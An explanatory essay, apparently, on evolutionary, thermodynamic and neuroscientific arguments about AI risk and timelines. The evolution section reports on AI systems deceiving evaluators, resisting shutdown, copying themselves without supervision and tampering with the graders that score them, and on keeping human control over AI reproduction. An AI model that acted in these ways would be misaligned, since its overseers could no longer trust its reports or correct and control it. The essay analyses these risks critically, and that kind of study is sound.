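The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average difference, over all copies, between a copy and its original.

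Lewontin's three conditions establish that selection is at work, but not which trait will spread. In an invented example, half of all chatbots flatter their users, and companies make three copies of each flatterer and two of each other chatbot, so average fitness is 2.5. The first term is (0.5 × 3) / 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.1, and if the copies are exact, the share of flatterers rises from 50% to 60%. If developers instead retrain the flatterers' copies and a third of them stop flattering, the second term is 0.6 × (−1/3) = −0.2, and the share falls from 50% to 40%. The three conditions hold in both cases.

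### Domestic animals and feral ones

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals are copied and how much their success depends on their own features instead of luck. Rabbits would be near the Darwinian end of most dimensions. Empires are a marginal case, since some grow at the expense of others but none has a clear moment of reproduction.

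AI development differs from the standard case in several ways that Boudry and Friederich consider important.

| Dimension | Standard natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
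| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating, with nobody in charge | Developers, customers and regulators |

A less Darwinian process is not always safer. Bacteria also inherit from many sources, and the genes they pick up from unrelated bacteria help them become resistant to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with an AI system that finds useful code and adds it to itself instead of waiting for the right mutation. Inheriting from many sources therefore makes the evolution of AI systems harder to predict with standard theory, but could also make it faster.

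The last row of the table matters most. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions because they vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates.

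Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he predicts selfishness from the record of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but point out that the difference is crucial to whether an animal bites. Their objection succeeds against the argument as Hendrycks states it, but it does not show that AI will be safe, since some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could do much the same with AI.

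Hendrycks can reply that companies are not free to breed whatever they like, because competitors will overtake any company that is too careful. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer over the decades despite competition. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers, and the settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, which has a short list of known ways to fail, and that engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks.

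They also say that breeders managed without understanding their materials, since people bred crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about DNA. But in their own worrying example of what could go wrong, breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident when a dormant gene became active again. This happened even though the breeders controlled the plants' reproduction and were not selecting for poison.

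Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. But the two philosophers doubt that this process would last, because a superintelligent system would probably plan its own successors instead of leaving them to trial and error. Natural selection would then be the wrong theory of how AI systems develop, but the system's plans could still be bad for people.

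### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a warning about "evolvable AI" by the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the well-known evolutionary theorist Eörs Szathmáry. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

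The authors wanted humans to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Partial control might backfire, because the systems that escape it leave more copies of themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that they compared this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

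Boudry replied first in essays. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he matched the breeder scenario to domestication and the ecosystem scenario to going feral. AI developers already use evolutionary methods that generate variants of a prompt or a model and keep the best. He argued that these methods are plainly a form of domestication, because people define the tests and decide what to copy. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He then sent PNAS a shorter version as a letter, in which he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the authors' view of how close it was "overstated".

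Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare disasters. Arithmetic supports their point about testing. A system that fails disastrously once in a million uses has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If people then use it a billion times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

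On 10 July the journal published a letter from two researchers at the Indian Council of Medical Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, liked the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thought regulators could not use it until someone made it measurable. They proposed checking an AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

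- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Developers of powerful agents would also keep records of each system's ancestry, and would not release any system that could obtain computing power or deploy itself without supervision. The list is useful because Boudry and his opponents could apply it to the same system and see where they differ. However, Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly supply prohibitions, and they do not say how much persistence or variation is too much.

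Boudry returned to the dispute in *What Does AI Want?*, whose subtitle gives the answer as "nothing much".

### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that AI systems can evolve in the broad sense, that people control most of this evolution today, and that losing that control would be very dangerous. They disagree about three things.

One question is how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI models have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this did not result from evolution, but think it could open the way to an ecosystem scenario. Copying is only one of the five properties on Rana and Singh's list, though others are appearing too. Rana and Singh describe an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. In a discussion on his newsletter, Boudry offers computer viruses as a counterexample. He says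 they have been spreading and constantly mutating since the 1980s, and have come nowhere near causing civilisation to collapse. But his own paper with Friederich weakens this counterexample, because it lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution on the grounds that they have no source of variation. A system that could rewrite itself intelligently would have such a source.

Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. In his letter, Boudry attributed the deception seen so far to training, not evolution. Müller and colleagues reply that its origin hardly matters, because a system that can deceive people has power over them and might use it to reproduce. They are right that the danger is the same, but if the deception comes from training,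 evolutionary biology does not predict it. Boudry and Friederich's objection also has a gap, because behaviour that misleads evaluators can spread without any motive. If people copy the systems they rate highly, they will also copy any they have overrated.

The third disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues quote the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, arguing that when societal collapse is possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This stronger rule drops the requirement that measures be cost-effective. It would also apply to any catastrophe that at least one expert took seriously, so it can't help anyone choose between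 them. Müller and colleagues add that Hendrycks reached a similar view from a background in AI, but this is limited support because they used his paper in making their own argument.

### A model in which deceiving the breeder pays

Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine what selection would favour. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models programs that design their own successors. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and people decide how much computing power each program gets, which is its fitness. Programs never return to an earlier design, so their possible histories form an endlessly branching tree.

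Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because each program in a line could forever design a slightly worse successor. To rule this out, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each gain, the fittest of them outgrow everything else, and average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of programs can reach.

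Harris then makes fitness the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Suppose ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2. Average fitness approaches 12, which is possible only if both parts approach their maximum, so the population ends up as able and as deceptive as possible.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Harris assumes that deception helps programs reproduce, that it doesn't reduce their ability, and that programs inherit deception and ability separately. If evaluators caught deceivers and cut off their computing power, selection would favour honesty under the same theorem. People in the model also never change their tests in response to what they see, whereas Boudry and Friederich rely on developers noticing a bad trait and selecting against it. Even so, the model weakens Boudry and Friederich's case, because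 it is a breeder scenario in which people control reproduction throughout, and selection still favours deception as long as the breeders can be fooled.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automatic tests instead of human judgment. Systems might still cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour the ability to fool people in particular. He also warns that high average fitness is not enough if a single bad program can do unlimited harm.

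### A model in which helping people pays

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, ask in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Their answer is that helping can work like insurance. Copies of the same model share weights and data centres, so one failure can hit all of them at once. Helping slows a lineage's growth somewhat in normal times, but it protects the lineage in a disaster if people are more likely to restore copies that have been helpful.

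In the simplest version, disasters occur with probability p per generation, and helping costs a copy a fraction c of its resources. People restore only helpful copies, and AI systems cannot restore themselves. If a share x of the copies helps, the lineage multiplies by a number proportional to x in a disaster and by a number proportional to 1 − cx otherwise. Growth compounds, so the share that wins in the long run maximises the average logarithm:

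p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − cx)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)c / (1 − cx), so x = p/c. A lineage in which nobody helps grows fastest until the first disaster, which wipes it out.

The full formula subtracts something for mistakes in deciding whom to restore and something for the AI systems' ability to restore themselves. If s is the probability that people restore a helpful copy, 1 − s is the probability that they restore an unhelpful one, and h is the systems' capacity to restore themselves as a fraction of the human capacity, then

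x = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

with x set to zero if this comes out negative. With a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% cost of helping, the results are:

| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | AI self-restoration (h) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Selection can therefore favour helpfulness without anybody programming it in, but the effect is fragile. It disappears if people are right only 85% of the time, or if AI systems gain about a fifth of the human capacity to restore them. It can also disappear if the AI population grows, because a fixed amount of human help is then spread more thinly. Extra rewards for helpful systems in normal times would strengthen the incentive, and if they made up for everything a system loses by helping, every copy would help.

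People also have to keep making the effort to judge AI systems, but if everyone benefits from the result, those who leave the work to others do better. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among humans, with careful and careless people as two inherited types. This is the least convincing part of their model, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, long enough to pass a law or pay a public agency to do the judging.

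Lo and Zhao also find that some helpfulness may not be enough for human survival, and that strict control can fail because, when evaluation is imperfect and penalties are heavy, a lineage may gain more by looking compliant than by complying. They cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This is direct evidence that agents will attack a test, but not of evolution, which would require the successful agents to leave more descendants.

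### What would evolve?

These authors differ on what counts as an individual in AI evolution. Harris treats a program as the individual, while Lo and Zhao use a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. Rana and Singh would also track prompts, memories and tools. The choice matters because selection favours whatever helps the unit that gets copied. For instance, if companies are the units that survive or fail, selection could favour models that serve their company well without spreading copies of themselves.

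Szathmáry's idea of a "major transition" raises the same problem. He and John Maynard Smith introduced the term in 1995 for changes in how living things store and pass on information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes another feature of these transitions: things that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Complex cells, for example, arose when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe. Critics objected that the original list of eight transitions mixed different kinds of event. The list included human language, which did not merge people into a larger organism.

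Szathmáry warns that a new transition could end with AI replacing or dominating humans. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey defines the term more carefully. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he distinguishes changes in how information is stored from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI has clearly brought the first kind of change, but that does not establish the second. In a later PNAS article, whose abstract appears in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the combination as a unit.

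In that case, asking whether selection favours AI over humans would be a mistake, like asking whether it favours a cell over the bacteria that became part of it. This is not necessarily good news for humans, because the bacteria, though they survived, lost the ability to live on their own.

### The argument without natural selection

The case for keeping people in control of copying passes the removal test. A program that copies itself without permission uses other people's computers, and if it has a fault, people must find every copy to correct it. These are good reasons to prevent unsupervised copying even if selection never makes any system more selfish. Hendrycks's worry about companies cutting corners on safety also passes the test, because it concerns competition between companies and does not depend on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

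His argument does not support the forecast that the most influential AI systems will be selfish. It gives no reason to expect selfishness as the usual result unless selection is blind, and selection can be blind only if people have already lost control of the systems' reproduction. While people keep that control, the outcome depends on what they select for and how easily they can be fooled. Evidence on how often misleading behaviour gets past evaluators, and whether developers then build on the systems responsible, would therefore be more useful for judging the forecast than evidence about lions and cuckoos.

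## Thermodynamics: is the brain close to the physical limits of computing?

In a dialogue he published in late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He reasoned that a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) back across its membrane, along every stretch of fibre, before it can fire again. If he is right, physics allows machines that think using far less energy than people do. Jacob Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth" and that the brain is nearly as efficient as a practical computer can be.

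The dispute matters because it might bear on how quickly AI could surpass the brain. Cannell set out the reasoning in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). If the brain is a million times less efficient than the best practical computer, hardware could keep improving about a millionfold after machines match the brain. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, though AI systems doing the research might complete it much sooner. But if the brain is already near the practical limit, engineers will have used up most of the available improvements just to match it, leaving little room for a sudden leap.

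Cannell expects enormous but mostly smooth change. He does not conclude that AI is safe, and thinks that if it drives humanity extinct, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people economically.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some heat. A bit has two possible states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possibilities become one. Entropy is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of possible states, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to take up at least as much as the bit loses. Temperature is the exchange rate between entropy and energy, which gives the Landauer limit:

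E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

A brain running on 20 watts uses 20 joules each second, enough to erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits. Physicists often give such small energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so the limit is about 0.02 eV per bit.

The limit applies only to erasing information. Adding two 32-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases about 32 bits, but moving a bit from one place to another requires no minimum amount of energy. A reversible computer would avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

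Cooling the computer lowers the limit in proportion to its temperature, but it doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit takes about a quarter as much energy as at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. However, even a perfect refrigerator uses energy to move that heat out into the room, which brings the total back to exactly the room-temperature figure.

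Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit also doesn't determine how many bits a brain or computer must erase to complete a task. When someone spends a minute multiplying two four-digit numbers in their head, their brain uses about 1,200 joules. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication almost instantly on well under a thousandth of a watt. Even if neurons were extremely efficient components, the brain would still be an inefficient way to do arithmetic.

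### What neurons spend

Measurements of real neurons are much closer to Yudkowsky's figure than to the limit. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, estimates that sending one bit across a chemical synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes about 10^5 kT of energy, or roughly 140,000 times the Landauer limit. Storing one bit in a synapse during learning takes about 5 × 10^6 kT, or 7 million times the limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million times the limit falls between the two.

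*Brain activity and cognition* reports a classic measurement of the blowfly visual system, which uses about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, some 17 million times the limit. The review equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. That looks like an error, since 10,000 ATP molecules supply only about 8 × 10^-16 joules, but even the smaller figure is nearly 300,000 times the limit.

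One recent paper disagrees sharply. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, conclude that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. A preprint on the same model, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), shows the calculation. It credits the brain with 6.24 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits, the size of two double-precision numbers:

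3 × 10^-21 × 6.24 × 10^18 × 128 ≈ 2.4 watts

The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which is 1.26 times the physical minimum for the estimated number of operations. But that estimate comes from a simulated model of neurons arranged in spheres, and nobody has observed a brain doing double-precision arithmetic. If the true count were a thousand times lower, the brain would use 1,260 times the minimum. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed amount of computation, which is the point in dispute.

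### Reliable bits, wires and analogue sums

Cannell knows that neurons use far more energy than kT ln 2, but he gives three reasons to think any practical computer must too. A reply posted in April 2023, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three as claims about physics.

The first is reliability. A bit needs an energy barrier between its two states to stop heat from flipping it. The chance that a thermal jolt gets over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a jolt gets over a 0.1 eV barrier about one time in 50, and a 1 eV barrier about once in 10^17. Cannell takes 1 eV as the realistic energy needed for a reliable bit, which is about 50 times the Landauer limit. Accepting this figure would cut Yudkowsky's gap from a factor of 500,000 to about 10,000.

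The critic answers that a computer needs to have this energy but doesn't need to waste it. A heavy castle gate keeps people out because it is hard to lift, but with a good counterweight the guards can raise and lower it with little effort. In the same way, a device could lower the barrier, erase the bit and recover most of the energy. Cannell had cited the engineer Michael Frank for the higher energy figure, and the critic points out that Frank's paper describes this kind of recovery. Cannell replied that ordinary computers throw away the whole bit energy every time, and that kT ln 2 applies only to erasure that is infinitely slow or fails half the time.

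The critic has the stronger argument on the physics. Slow erasure can be reliable and use little energy, and the energy needed above the theoretical minimum shrinks as the time allowed grows. Erasure can use less than 1 eV without being infinitely slow. But Cannell is right that nobody builds computers this way, and the machinery that raises and lowers the barriers would also use energy.

The second reason is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of elements, each about a nanometre long, that use up to 1 eV apiece to pass on a bit. By his figures, the brain has about a million kilometres of fibre carrying around 10 bits a second, so signalling should take about 1 watt. He says this is within about a factor of ten of what the brain uses. The critic's counterexample is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light in an optical fibre and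 current in a superconductor also lose very little. Cannell thinks optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconductors too impractical. He may be right about both, but the loss he describes depends on a wire's material and voltage, so it is not a limit set by thermodynamics.

Wiring accounts for most of the energy that present chips use. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Even the addition uses about 200,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing 32 bits.

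Cannell's third reason is that synapses multiply analogue signals represented by numbers of particles, which fluctuate. A count of N particles typically varies by about the square root of N. Telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) therefore takes about 256², or 65,536, particles, and at 0.1 eV each the multiplication takes around 6,500 eV. The critic replies that a computer doesn't have to multiply this way. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, which need take no more than 0.32 eV.

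| Task | Minimum set by physics | Cannell's practical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit reliably | 0.02 eV, if done slowly | About 1 eV |
| Move one bit one nanometre | None | 0.1 to 1 eV |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | Less than 0.32 eV | Over 6,000 eV in analogue form |

The right-hand column could still be a good forecast of what engineers will achieve in the next decade or two. Cannell says that this was all he meant, and in the discussion he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". The critic objects that leaving out "conventional" matters, because people who know some physics treat the laws of thermodynamics as close to certain, and a guess about the future of superconductors doesn't justify that confidence.

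Estimates of how far computers are from their physical limits also vary widely depending on which limit is used. Cannell puts 2021 graphics chips (GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs) within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits. But conventional computers use tens of millions of times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on that scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

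### What three physicists said

In 2020 Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked three physicists a related question. He wanted an upper limit on the brain's computing power for a report on how much a machine would need to match it (the subject of the next section). He argued that the brain has enough energy for at most about 10^22 bit erasures a second, so a computer doing 10^22 arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s) should be enough to do whatever the brain does.

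David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute accepted this as a first pass. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he thought it might get into a popular science journal but not a physics journal. Landauer's original formula describes a simple system in contact with one heat bath (a source of heat). The brain has several, constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once, so making the argument rigorous would be a large research project. Wolpert also expected the ceiling to be far too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit. He had found that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within a factor of about 100 of the limit. He expected neurons to do much worse, though he said he didn't know.

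Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, was more confident in the ceiling. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he was "very convinced" that the brain performs no more than about 10^22 erasures a second. He also found it very reasonable to move from a limit on erasures to a limit on FLOP/s, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead. But he thought it very unlikely that the brain gets anywhere near the limit, because much of its energy goes to keeping cells alive, and because building a useful computer that approaches the limit is an extraordinarily hard engineering problem, which evolution has probably not solved either.

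Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought the true figure was almost certainly many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below this ceiling. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) records him comparing the ceiling to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. He still found it useful against people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

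All three thought the brain was probably far from the Landauer limit, which supports Yudkowsky on the physics. But none of them was asked about Cannell's practical frontier, and a bound that is safe because it is so loose doesn't show how close the brain is to that frontier.

Wolpert and Riedel disagreed about reversible computing. Wolpert said that it saves no energy if you want to use the machine again, because you must eventually erase the input and everything the machine stored along the way. Riedel replied with a standard trick, due to the physicist Charles Bennett, in which you copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards. This clears the intermediate results without erasing them, so only the input and the answer need erasing. If a computation has 1,000 bits of input and output and a million bits of intermediate results, that reduces the erasures about a thousandfold.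 Riedel's reply seems right for long computations, but he added that the trick isn't worth using while computers waste thousands of kT on every operation for other reasons. Kaplan thought it unlikely that anything as big and warm as a brain computes reversibly.

### A brain the size of a factory

If Cannell is right and no practical machine will ever beat the brain's efficiency, a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory", according to the top comment under his 2023 post. A data centre isn't bound by the food supply that limited our ancestors' brains to 20 watts, or by the width of the birth canal, which limits the size of a baby's head.

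A one-gigawatt site uses 50 million times the power of a brain, so at the brain's efficiency it could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. If its computers were a thousand times less efficient, it could still run 50,000. Cannell himself estimated that 1,000 GPUs from 2021 would have enough memory for one brain-sized network and could run 1,000 copies of it at once. If each GPU and its cooling used a kilowatt, a gigawatt would run a million copies.

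Fifty million ordinary minds are not equivalent to one much better mind. Another commenter argued that no number of fast, cooperating chimpanzees could do the science that one human can, so a network three times the size of a human brain might achieve more than many normal-sized ones. Cannell doubts that size alone would bring another jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans, because he thinks language and culture made most of the difference. Thermodynamics can't settle this disagreement, which is about learning and culture.

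Different conclusions about AI therefore need different things.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI systems can greatly outdo people | Enough chips and electricity, even at worse than the brain's efficiency |
| One system improves enormously overnight on the chips it already has | Much better software |
| AI systems design better chips and improve again within months | Room to improve on present chips, and factories that can make the new ones quickly |
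| A machine smarter than a person runs on 20 watts | Better efficiency than the brain's |

Only the last row depends directly on whether the brain is near the frontier. Cannell most wants to refute the overnight leap, but his physics doesn't bear on that scenario, because rewriting a program doesn't change the efficiency of the chips it runs on. He argues separately that the brain's learning methods are also hard to beat, but concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative".

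Cannell's work does bear on the third row. If each further gain in ability takes more chips and power stations, it also takes time, and in 2023 he pointed out that Nvidia was not yet making a million high-end GPUs a year. Efficiency affects how fast and how expensively AI can grow, and so how much time people have to notice trouble and respond. He compares himself to someone checking whether a particular bomb test will ignite the atmosphere, who doesn't have to show that no future technology could. That is fair, but his argument therefore doesn't rule out slower routes to catastrophe.

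In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. They contrast the brain's 12 watts with the 21 megawatts used by Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of the time. Unlike Cannell's objection, theirs would apply even to the factory-sized brain. But it requires an estimate of how much computation superintelligence needs, and thermodynamics doesn't provide one. Stiefel and Coggan say that converting what a nervous system does into FLOP/s is "at least not trivial", and they don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle.

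### The accelerationist version

Effective accelerationists instead use thermodynamics to argue that AI should advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing researcher who co-founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, argues that physics favours systems that are good at capturing useful energy and turning it into heat. In his view, intelligent civilisations are very good at this, so the universe tends towards more intelligence, and people should help it along.

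The argument draws on the physicist Jeremy England. In 2013 England derived a minimum amount of heat that anything must release when it copies itself. In simplified form, if copies appear at rate g and fall apart at rate d, and the internal entropy stays the same, then

heat released per copy ≥ kT ln(g/d)

Something that copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it decays must release at least 7 kT of heat per copy. Growth therefore requires releasing heat, but a process can release a lot of heat without producing growth, as a forest fire does.

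England's later idea of "dissipative adaptation" comes closer to supporting the accelerationists' argument. When an outside source of energy drives a group of particles, changes that absorb and release a lot of energy are hard to undo, so the group may drift towards arrangements suited to that source. Physicists were interested but cautious. The Harvard biophysicist Eugene Shakhnovich told *Quanta Magazine* in 2014 that the ideas were extremely speculative, especially when applied to life. In 2017, after England's group had simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals, the physicist Michael Lässig called the work pioneering but thought it might be too early to say whether it generalised. Applying the results to civilisations would be a much larger extrapolation.

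Even if thermodynamics were proven to favour intelligence, that wouldn't show that people should speed up its development. Thermodynamics also favours the rusting of iron, and that is no reason to make iron rust faster. A civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity could release just as much heat, so the principle gives no reason to prefer a future with people in it. Accelerationists can still argue that faster growth cures diseases and reduces poverty, or that slowing down would give governments too much power. Those arguments pass the removal test because they don't depend on the physics.

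## Neuroscience: the brain's computing power as a guide to when AI arrives

Forecasters have long tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the brain's computing power. They estimate how many operations a brain performs each second and how fast computing is getting cheaper, then work out when a machine that powerful will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way in 1988 and arrived at roughly 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with his projection and attacks the method at length.

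The obvious gap in Moravec's reasoning is software, since a fast computer is useless without the right program. AI developers now get the program by training a network, which takes far more computing than running it once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A forecast therefore needs estimates of how fast the brain computes and how much computing it takes to train a network that can match the brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the first for Open Philanthropy, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate the second.

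### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which counts signals. When a neuron fires, a pulse travels along its fibre to its synapses, and each synapse pushes the next neuron towards firing or away from it. A computer can imitate each push with a little arithmetic, so

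FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Round numbers show how much the answer can vary:

| Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 10 | 10^15 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

The top and bottom rows match the range Carlsmith found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17. Many earlier writers had done similar sums. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron and one firing per second to get 10^15. The estimates differ mostly because the writers assumed different numbers of synapses and different firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, because they all rely on counting signals and would all be wrong if that approach is wrong.

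The number of operations per signal is the hardest of the three to estimate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once assumed 1,000, to account for interactions in the branches where a neuron receives signals, and got 10^19 FLOP/s. The philosopher Paul Thagard treated proteins as processors too and got 10^21. Henry Markram, who led a large brain simulation project, estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29.

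The functional method avoids this problem by starting from what a piece of the brain does. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations a second, then multiplied by 100,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted this method less, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and recent neural network models of its cells suggested higher numbers. Image-recognition networks can be compared with the visual cortex in a similar way, but nobody is sure what else the visual cortex does. He took the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his main range was not much too low.

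Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit as a ceiling, and briefly discussed estimates based on how much information moves around the brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. Computers faster than 10^15 FLOP/s already existed in 2020. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17, and a $10,000 graphics chip could do about 10^14.

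Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain, not the minimum necessary. He compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can inspect is an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. His estimate therefore doesn't rule out a machine that matches the brain with much less computing.

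### What the neuroscientists disputed

The experts disagreed about where the burden of proof lay. Some, such as Markus Meister, started from simple models that had worked and wanted a reason before adding anything to them. Others started from the brain's full biological complexity and thought any omission had to be justified. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm, thought it best to use the most conservative estimate until the matter was settled.

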